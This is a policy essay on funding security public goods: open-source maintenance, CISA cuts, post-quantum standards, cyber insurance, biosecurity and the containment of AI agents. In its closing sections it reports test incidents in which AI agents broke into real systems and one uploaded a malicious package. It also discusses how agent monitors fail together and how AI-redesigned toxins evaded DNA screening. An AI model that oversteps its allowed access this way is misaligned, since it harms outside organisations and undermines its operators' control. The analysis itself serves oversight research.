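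Two other shared services have lost federal funding or come close to losing it. The CVE database, the public catalog that gives known flaws their identification numbers, depends on a federal contract with the nonprofit MITRE. In April 2025 that contract came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it for 11 months. Defenders use the numbers to make sure they are talking about the same flaw, so a lapse would have caused confusion far beyond the United States. In September 2025 CISA stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had given state and local governments free warnings and monitoring. The center began charging for membership, which turned something close to a public good into a club good, and governments with the smallest budgets are the most likely to drop out.

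In Europe, some public money goes directly to open-source projects. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the PHP audit that led to the discovery of the flaw behind October's emergency. In October 2026, NLnet (2026), a Dutch foundation that distributes EU funds, announced grants for 47 projects. The ones it highlights include an open design for a wind turbine, a simulator for circuit boards and software for decentralized online shops. Most of these are new tools or features, and paying for them does little to fix old flaws in widely used software.

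The aims of EU policy help explain this. The European Commission's *EU Open Source Strategy* presents open source mainly as a way to replace proprietary products from outside the EU. A government office that moves from an American product to a European open-source one becomes less dependent on a foreign company, but it also gives the maintainers of the new product, and of every library it uses, another user to protect.

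### Whether voluntary funding could be enough

The case for relying on donors is stronger than their cash figures suggest. Companies as large as Microsoft or Google can easily afford to help open-source projects, and they have a lot to lose if the projects fail. Donors also moved faster than the government. Alpha-Omega's engineers started work about a month after Anthropic announced Glasswing. CISA's acting director planned early in 2026 to hire 300 people, but most of the prospective hires were still waiting for clearance in September. A donor can also hire someone the maintainers already trust, which a federal agency would find difficult.

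A supporter of this view could add that donors have only just started giving. If 2026's spending doesn't reduce the backlog, companies that depend on the software will notice and can give more.

Donors may do useful work for selfish reasons, so their motives matter mainly because they affect which work gets done. AI companies have paid for a lot of searching for flaws, which shows off their models, and less for the slower work that follows. They also do a different job from CISA. Glasswing looks for flaws in code, while a CISA adviser might visit a town and notice that its pump controls are on the open internet. Ji and Lohn are therefore only partly right when they argue in CyberScoop that AI companies have filled the gap left by cuts at CISA. They make much the same point themselves when they write that many of the most urgent repairs "have nothing to do with AI."

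Donors can also duplicate one another's work. Poireault reports that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the kernel's private list for reporting security flaws "almost entirely unmanageable." Many researchers had run similar AI tools on the code, so the list kept receiving duplicate reports. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Poireault that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to about 70. One good search of a program is enough, so if five funders all search the same famous program, they waste most of their money and a lot of the maintainers' time.

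The coalitions could prevent this by dividing up the work, as long as they talk to one another. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* (2026) announced that OpenSSF, itself a coalition, had joined another called MOSAIC to agree on consistent guidance for AI security. Joining may well be sensible, though each new group also adds meetings for the same few experts.

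A more serious problem is that the funding is short-term. Alpha-Omega funded its engineers for six months, then renewed the program for another six. An engineer who spends the first month learning how a project works has only a few productive months before the next funding decision, and may spend some of that time looking for another job. The need for this work seems unlikely to end so soon. The foundation that supports the programming languages Erlang and Elixir published one vulnerability in January 2026 and 80 in August, and says the work needs sustained funding.

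Public money doesn't necessarily last longer than private money. The CVE contract nearly ended overnight, and CISA lost almost a third of its people in about a year and a half. A five-year contract would help a maintainer whether a company or a government paid for it. Governments can at least pass laws that fund something for years, although they often don't.

A company that provides the best tool for free also controls who gets access. It is reasonable to restrict a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. But a maintainer whom Anthropic overlooks has no right of appeal, and the company has no particular duty to small projects or towns.

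Governments can interrupt access too. Ji and Lohn report that the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and later revoked them. Open-source teams often have members in several countries, so such controls could keep some members from using the tool that found the flaw they are fixing.

This objection should weaken as capable models spread. The Chinese company Z.ai has released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that early research suggests may match the leading American models at cybersecurity. Maintainers can run it without an invitation from Anthropic, though criminals can run it too. As access to a good model becomes less important, the time to act on what it finds matters more.

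Finally, private gifts may **displace public money**. For example, the 2027 budget request would eliminate $45 million that CISA provides to partners for cybersecurity training, and the agency says it would direct people to other free resources. Taxpayers save money and nobody loses if those resources are as good, but if a donor later stops paying for them, the public program will no longer exist to take over.

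But donations can't explain most of the cuts. Employees began leaving CISA in large numbers in 2025, a year before Glasswing, and Cybersecurity Dive describes other motives for the cuts, such as conservatives' anger over the agency's work on election misinformation. The more realistic worry is that successful private programs will make it easier for a government to leave the cuts in place.

### How a public standard raised private spending

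A fairly cheap public decision can lead companies to spend billions of dollars on protection, so a government doesn't always have to pay for it itself. One example is the move to quantum-resistant cryptography, encryption that even a future quantum computer shouldn't be able to break.

No firewall maker could have started this alone. Two computers can communicate securely only if both use the same method of encryption, so a customer gains little from a new method that nobody else has adopted. A vendor that invented one would also struggle to convince buyers that it was safe. The US standards agency, NIST, dealt with both problems by running a public competition among cryptographers and publishing the winning methods as a standard, a public good that anyone can use.

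The government then required some of its own networks to use the new methods. According to Software Strategies Blog, the National Security Agency's guidance is that equipment such as routers on the most sensitive federal networks should support and prefer the new encryption by 2026 and use only that encryption by 2030. New purchases for those networks should comply by default from January 1, 2027. NIST has also proposed phasing out the older methods more widely, discouraging them after 2030 and disallowing them in 2035.

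These deadlines create sales because many installed firewalls can't handle the new encryption methods. The new methods use larger keys, and during the transition a connection may use an old method and a new one together. A firewall that inspects encrypted traffic has to do this extra work for every connection, and a software update won't be enough for many older machines.

In June 2026 Gartner expected spending on firewall equipment to grow by 7.8% in 2027. In September it raised that to 13.4%, attributing the change to quantum-resistant cryptography. The revision adds $1.08 billion to the 2027 forecast and $1.84 billion to the 2030 forecast, for a total of about $6.2 billion over the four years from 2027. Gartner left its forecasts for the other 40 categories of security spending unchanged, apart from exchange rates. This makes the revision an unusually clean example of a public rule affecting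 private spending, although the sales are still only forecast.

The extra spending for 2027 alone is about 270 times Glasswing's cash donations, and the government doesn't have to pay for most of it. Some of the spending only brings forward purchases that customers would have made later, since Gartner now expects slightly slower growth in 2030 than it did in June. The spending still benefits outsiders, because every organization that adopts the new encryption makes adopting it more useful for others.

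The first buyers will be organizations with deadlines and money. Gartner expects at least 20% of customers in government, finance and defense to upgrade in 2027, and more than 30% in 2028. North America and Europe account for 68% of the increase forecast for 2030. But Gartner expects every major firewall maker to sell equipment that supports the new encryption by 2028. A small utility that replaces a worn-out firewall after that could get the new encryption even if it doesn't know to ask for it.

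This approach works because firewall makers can charge for what the rule requires. Open-source encryption libraries also have to support the new methods, but their maintainers get no money from a rule about what federal agencies may buy. The OpenSSL team has to do that work on top of its 70 security messages a month.

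## Whether anyone pays for protection against catastrophe

Firewall makers can profit from a rule about encryption because thousands of organizations buy firewalls anyway, but few organizations regularly buy protection against a disaster that has never happened. The company best placed to prevent such a disaster may also have much less to lose than everyone else, so a decision that is sensible for the company can leave the public badly exposed.

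### Why a company's interest stops at bankruptcy

Suppose an electric utility is worth $500 million, and a long outage would cost the people and businesses it serves $20 billion. For $10 million a year, the utility could run backup controls that cut the yearly chance of such an outage from 0.5% to 0.25%. The controls would prevent $50 million of expected losses a year, far more than they cost. But under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only their stake in it. The controls would save the utility's owners just 0.25% of $500 million, or $1.25 million a year, so the owners turn the controls down.

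Lawsuits correct some ordinary spillovers by making companies pay for the harm they do to others, but they can't do much about catastrophes. A court could order the utility to pay the full $20 billion, but the utility would run out of money after $500 million. An outage costing $40 billion would be no worse for the owners than one costing $1 billion, because either would bankrupt the utility.

Real utilities are probably more careful than this. Their managers want to keep their jobs, often live in the area and may fear prosecution. Many utilities also have a regulator that decides what they may charge, and it could let the utility add the $10 million to its bills. With a million customers, each would pay $10 a year for protection worth $50. Convincing the regulator is difficult, though, because an event with a yearly chance of 0.5% happens about once in 200 years, so the utility could easily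 go decades without an outage whether or not it had the controls.

### How insurance could raise the stakes

Insurance can cover damages larger than the utility could pay itself. If the utility carried enough insurance to pay its victims $4 billion, the backup controls would cut the insurer's expected claims by $10 million a year, so the insurer could offer a discount that covered the full cost of the controls.

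The utility is unlikely to buy that much insurance voluntarily, since its owners would be paying to cover losses that bankruptcy already lets them avoid. US law addresses this problem for nuclear power by making reactor operators carry private insurance and pay into a shared fund if any of them has a serious accident. Together these cover about $16 billion, and each operator can lose money if another is careless.

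Insurers already have some effect on ordinary cybercrime. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from two international bodies that work with financial regulators, describes how heavy ransomware losses led insurers to demand stronger login checks and better-separated networks. It attributes the steadier number of claims mainly to customers' improved security. But its interviews also suggest that insurers give no discount for improvements beyond their minimum standard, so a utility that already met the standard would get no discount for its backup controls.

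The cyber insurance market is also small. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026) gives estimates from Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. Customers worldwide will pay about $16.4 billion for cyber insurance in 2026, compared with the $247.5 billion that Gartner expects them to spend on security. Premiums have grown about 5% a year since 2022. Between 60% and 70% of large companies have a policy, but only 10% to 20% of small and medium ones do, and Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) describes these shares as static.

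In the United States, cyber insurance claims are rising while prices fall. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that total premiums grew by 3.5% in 2025, to $9.46 billion, while the number of claims rose by 20%. Losses equaled about 53% of premiums, up from 48.7% the year before. Cheaper insurance may attract more buyers, but an insurer competing on price will find it hard to demand expensive precautions.

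Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's cyber losses. This figure is very rough, because estimates of total losses range from about $1 trillion to over $10 trillion a year. Cyber insurance premiums came to $15.3 billion in 2024. If insurers everywhere paid out 53% of that, they covered about 0.8% of the lowest loss estimate and less than 0.1% of the highest.

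### Limits, exclusions and losses that arrive together

Insurers cap what they will pay. According to Swiss Re, the average large company buys about $120 million of cover in the United States and $90 million in Europe, and about ten losses a year exceed the US figure. Currat and colleagues cite an anecdotal estimate that the largest companies can get around $750 million of cover. The 2024 attack on UnitedHealth, a US health company, cost it an estimated $2.87 billion.

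The table shows what the backup controls would be worth to the utility and its insurer together, assuming the insurance pays for losses beyond the owners' $500 million.

| Insurance | Total at stake | Yearly value of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $1.25 million |
| Average US large-company policy | $620 million | $1.55 million |
| About the largest available | $1.25 billion | $3.1 million |
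| Enough to justify the controls | $4 billion | $10 million |
| Enough to cover the whole outage | $20 billion | $50 million |

Even the largest policy would justify less than a third of the price, and it might not cover this kind of disaster at all. Cyber policies commonly exclude war, terrorism and hostile acts by governments. Those exclusions could have mattered after the July attacks on water systems, which US intelligence agencies suspected Iran of carrying out. Policies also generally exclude physical damage and injury, which would be a large part of the harm from a long power outage. Currat and colleagues note that a few insurers sell separate cover for cyber war or physical damage.

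Many policies also exclude failures of infrastructure such as power grids and undersea cables, which removes a reason for insurers to help pay for prevention. An insurer that covered thousands of shops and factories against blackouts would lose heavily if the grid failed, so it would have good reason to help the utility buy backup controls.

Insurers have these exclusions because a single event can produce claims from many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will almost always have between 70 and 130, so it can operate safely with a few tens of millions of dollars beyond the expected $100 million. Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same cloud service, which has a 1% chance of failing in a year and costing each of them $1 million.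 The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but if the service fails, the insurer owes $10 billion.

Real customers share suppliers in a similar way. Three companies provide over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and Currat and colleagues warn that an AI model able to exploit unpatched flaws in common software could cause losses at thousands of insured organizations at once. Insurers pass between half and three-quarters of their cyber premiums to reinsurers like Swiss Re, but the five largest reinsurers handle most of that business, so the risk is concentrated in a few companies. A study by Swiss Re's research institute and the London School of Economics, reported by Hinton (2026) in *Swiss Re*, concludes that extreme losses of this kind exceed what private companies can bear. Swiss Re might welcome a government taking over its worst risks, but it is also turning away business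 it could charge for.

Insurers can sell some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. The investors earn interest in normal years and lose some or all of their money if the catastrophe happens. In November 2026, the insurer Beazley was seeking at least $200 million from a cyber catastrophe bond (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). The whole catastrophe bond market had just passed $66 billion (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026*). Beazley's target is about 0.3% of that market and 1% of the cost of the utility's outage. Investors have the money to put much more into cyber bonds. But they buy hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market, and an attack that stopped half the economy would hurt their other investments too.

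Many insurers haven't decided what to do about AI. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study in which the research organization RAND found that some insurers exclude losses from AI, while most policies don't mention them. Swiss Re thinks ordinary policies may already cover many of these losses, because an AI model often counts as a computer system. Even so, an insurer that hasn't worked out whether it covers a risk is unlikely to ask customers to reduce it.

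Currat and colleagues suggest that governments and insurers could jointly cover losses from the worst attacks, as some countries do for terrorism. This would help victims recover, but it would prevent outages only if the government also required utilities to take precautions, since a utility that expects the government to pay has even less reason to buy backup controls.

### A model of banks that rely on AI agents

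A company can also endanger others through its connections, even if it is worth little. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models this for financial institutions that use AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

In the model, a compromise at one institution can spread to those connected to it, and from them to others. Each institution chooses how much to spend on prevention, which means making a disastrous action impossible in advance, for example by capping the payments an agent can send. Prevention c runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and each extra bit costs more than the last. An institution looking after itself chooses the first amount below, while the second is best for everyone:

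c (chosen) = (wλ/κ) × M

c (best) = (wλ/κ) × z

- w is the loss to an institution from a compromise
- λ (lambda) is the rate at which compromises begin
- κ (kappa) is how quickly prevention becomes expensive
- M is 1 plus the routes by which a compromise could spread from the institution and come back to it
- z is 1 plus all the routes by which a compromise could spread from the institution to anyone

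Longer routes count for less, because a compromise is less likely to travel the whole way.

A payment processor might be able to pass a compromise to ten banks that can't pass one back, with each connection counting as 0.1. The processor's M is 1 and its z is 2, so it buys half as much prevention as it should. If it served 40 banks, its z would be 5 and it would buy only a fifth of what it should. The banks each have an M and a z of 1, so they buy the right amount. The whole shortage is at the processor, and a regulator who set requirements by size alone could miss it.

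Nagaraj and Lee point out that each institution's best choice is the same whatever the others do. A meeting to build trust wouldn't help, because the processor isn't waiting for the banks to act first. They conclude that only cutting the connections or imposing a minimum level of prevention would close the gap. That slightly overstates the case, because ten banks could sign a contract to pay the processor to protect itself better, though two hundred institutions would find it much harder to agree on one.

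They illustrate the result with 200 simulated institutions, each able to spread a compromise directly to six others on average. Requiring each to adopt its best level of prevention lowers expected harm by 39.1%. They chose the numbers to show how the model works and did not estimate them from real banks. The 39.1% also leaves out the cost of the extra prevention. Calculated from the paper's parameters, the total of harm and prevention costs falls by only about 14%, which is still a good return.

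In the model, institutions differ only in their connections, and protecting one doesn't send attackers to another. The draft is also inconsistent about how far compromises spread, since its theorem counts every route while its list of assumptions describes a single step. If compromises spread only one step, the average gap in the simulation would be less than a third as large.

Nagaraj and Lee also consider institutions whose agents all run on the same AI model. A flaw in that model could affect all of them at once, and each new user makes the model a more valuable target. They argue that monitoring can't prevent such an irreversible disaster, because the agent has already acted by the time monitoring detects the problem. This follows from their assumption that the action takes no time. A bank that held large payments for an hour would give a monitor time to stop them. Nagaraj and Lee accept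 this but classify the delay as prevention.

They also argue that better detection makes catastrophes more likely by pushing attackers toward undetectable methods. In their example, the share of effort that attackers put into these methods rises from 14% to almost 100% as spending on detection grows. But they assume that attackers always make the same total effort and never give up. Against a capable enough attacker, the best amount to spend on detection under their formula is zero, which is a good reason to be cautious about the assumption.

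### Failure of critical infrastructure

Power and water companies pay for security. They can buy monitoring for industrial equipment, systems that separate the controls from the office network, and backup controls. Accenture's purchase of Dragos, an industrial security firm, suggests that Accenture expects this demand to grow. Gartner's published breakdown sorts spending by product instead of by industry, so it doesn't show how much utilities spend on security or how much of that goes to protection against the worst disasters.

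The market works well when the same product prevents both small and large failures. A utility that buys monitoring to avoid a two-hour outage, for example, may also catch an attack that would have caused a two-week outage. The market works badly for things that are useful only in a disaster, such as a warehouse of spare transformers or a crew that can restart the grid without computers.

Some of the most useful protection isn't sold as a product, so totals for the security market don't include it. During the July attacks, water systems kept running partly because employees could operate the equipment by hand. A utility that automates its plant and lets those employees go saves money every year but loses that defense.

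Large US power companies must follow mandatory security standards, and regulators often let them recover the cost from customers. This arrangement is the most developed answer to the problem of the $500 million utility, because the people who would suffer from an outage pay for the protection. Water utilities have no equally detailed federal standards, and a town like Braham has few customers to share the cost.

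### Biological attack with AI's help

An engineered epidemic could cost far more than any outage. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) puts the pandemic's cost to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. Airlines, hotels and life insurers lose money in a pandemic, but each would receive only a tiny part of the benefit from preventing one.

**Early detection** means looking for a new pathogen before many people become ill, for instance by reading the genetic material in sewage or samples from airline passengers. Once a health agency publishes a warning, every country can use it, so the warning is close to a pure public good. The main customer is the government. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has paid private companies, including Ginkgo Bioworks, to collect and test travelers' samples. Drug companies might buy early data to start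 on a vaccine sooner, but they would want to keep it from their competitors.

**DNA synthesis screening** uses software to check laboratories' orders of custom DNA for sequences from dangerous organisms. The DNA manufacturer pays for the staff who investigate suspicious orders, but the public gets nearly all the benefit. A manufacturer that doesn't screen can be cheaper and faster, and an attacker would choose it. This makes screening a weakest-link problem in Varian's sense, so higher spending by careful manufacturers wouldn't fix it.

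Low spending on DNA screening software isn't necessarily a bad sign. The nonprofits SecureDNA and IBBIS give their software away, so the market for it could be close to zero even if every DNA manufacturer used it. Protection depends more on whether any manufacturer can skip screening. Many of the largest screen voluntarily. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from manufacturers that screen, but a May 2025 executive order called for that policy to be revised or replaced. Even a strict version of the policy would not have covered private buyers.

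AI also makes DNA screening harder. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign known toxins so that their DNA looked unfamiliar, and many of the designs got past screening software. They worked with the software's suppliers on a fix, but the updated tools still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Microsoft led the project, so in this case a private company paid for a fix that protects everyone.

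Hospitals and factories buy **protective equipment** such as masks every day, but they buy enough for normal use and have little reason to stockpile for an epidemic that may never come. In early 2020, US officials estimated that the country could need 3.5 billion high-quality masks in a year and had about 1% of that number in reserve. The Texas mask maker Prestige Ameritech had expanded during the 2009 flu pandemic, then had to lay off workers when hospitals went back to cheaper imports. After an experience like that, a manufacturer will want a long contract before it builds another factory.

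Some startups now work on biological defense. Valthos, which builds software for detecting and responding to biological threats, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $30 million from investors including OpenAI, Lux Capital and Founders Fund. A month later, Red Queen Bio raised $15 million, in a round led by OpenAI, to develop defenses as AI models become more capable. Together, the two rounds total about a ninth of what the data security company Cyera raised in September 2026.

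These investors expect somebody to buy the products eventually, and the most likely buyer is a government. Government demand can create a market if it is large and lasts long enough. For example, no hospital would stock certain drugs and vaccines against biological attack, but their makers gained a customer in 2004, when Congress set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield to buy such products over ten years.

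AI companies also pay for protection by restricting what their models will help with. The largest are worth far more than $20 billion, so limited liability weakens their incentives much less than it weakens the utility's. But even they couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic, and investigators might never establish which model the attacker used. A developer that releases an open-weight model has less control over how people use it afterward, whatever its incentives.

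### AI systems that act against their operators' intent

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases from that year in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The owners of those systems had never agreed to a test. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment.

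Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June, and the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. But in all these cases, the organization that ran the agent put others at risk without their knowledge.

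Most of the customers paying to contain AI agents are companies that want to use them. The access limits, gateways and monitoring they buy are part of the $2.8 billion market for securing AI, and venture funding for agent security is growing too. AI companies also do much of this work on their own models, but they don't publish comparable figures. There is much less public money for research. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, which is less than 1% of what customers will spend on securing AI in 2026.

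Optimists' best argument is that companies buy containment for their own sake, because an agent that ignores instructions might delete a company's database or send its money to a stranger. The same limits also protect outsiders, whereas no comparable everyday product prevents epidemics as a side effect. The 2026 incidents support the optimists' argument. A rule that let the test agents connect only to approved addresses could have stopped the break-ins, and such rules are an ordinary commercial product. Vendors also use revenue from thousands of customers to improve their tools, which AI companies can then use on more dangerous models.

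But some of the world's most capable AI companies connected their agents to the internet by mistake when they ran these tests, and other companies appear to be less careful. The Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites also found that 79% of organizations had agents creating access routes that were hard to monitor, and only 22% applied their access rules consistently. These figures suggest that much of the immediate problem is poor use of existing tools. Selling more tools may or may not improve how organizations use them.

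### Whether a tool for ordinary losses works in a disaster

A company worried about leaked records will probably start with a product that checks what data leaves its systems. The table compares such a product with strict limits on what an agent can do. Its entries are inferences from how the tools work.

| What happens | Monitoring for data leaks | Strict limits on access and actions |
|---|---|---|
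| An agent emails customer records to a stranger | Designed to catch this | Prevent it if the agent can't open the records |
| An agent breaks into another organization | May miss it, since none of the buyer's data has to leave | Prevent it if the agent can reach only approved addresses |
| An agent sends a dangerous command to a power plant | Probably misses it | Prevent it if the agent has no permission to send the command |
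| A user gets a model's help with a pathogen | Probably misses it, since the company loses no data | Do little, since the agent is only answering questions |
| Thousands of agents fail at once because they share a model | May fail too, if the monitor uses the same model | Still work if they don't depend on the model's judgment |

Buying more monitors doesn't eliminate shared failures. Nagaraj and Lee show that if N equally good monitors have errors with correlation r, averaging their results leaves a share (1 − r)/N + r of a single monitor's error variance. With r = 0.3, ten monitors leave 37%, a hundred leave about 31%, and no number leaves less than 30%. Combining monitors built on different models would help more, but a company that buys everything from one vendor may not get different models.

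Rare events are also hard to test for. A company whose agents mishandle data every week can soon tell whether a product works. But to be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, a tester needs about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Vendors can run that many simulated attacks, but only for dangers they have thought of. Records of past incidents don't help much either. Nagaraj and Lee argue that ordinary criminals cause most recorded incidents, while an attacker who wants to bring down the financial system may leave no record until the attempt succeeds.

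Even a tool that can stop a disaster may have the wrong settings. Suppose the $500 million utility uses an AI agent to help run its grid, and a monitor can pause the agent when an action looks dangerous. Each pause costs $100,000. The owners want a pause only if the chance of the $20 billion outage is above 1 in 5,000, because below that their own expected loss is less than $100,000. If everyone's losses are counted, the monitor should pause the agent whenever the chance is above 1 in 200,000. The utility could therefore buy an excellent monitor, use it properly and still let through many actions that the public would want it to stop. A regulator could correct this without a better product by requiring a stricter setting, but it would have to make the utility or its customers pay for the extra pauses.
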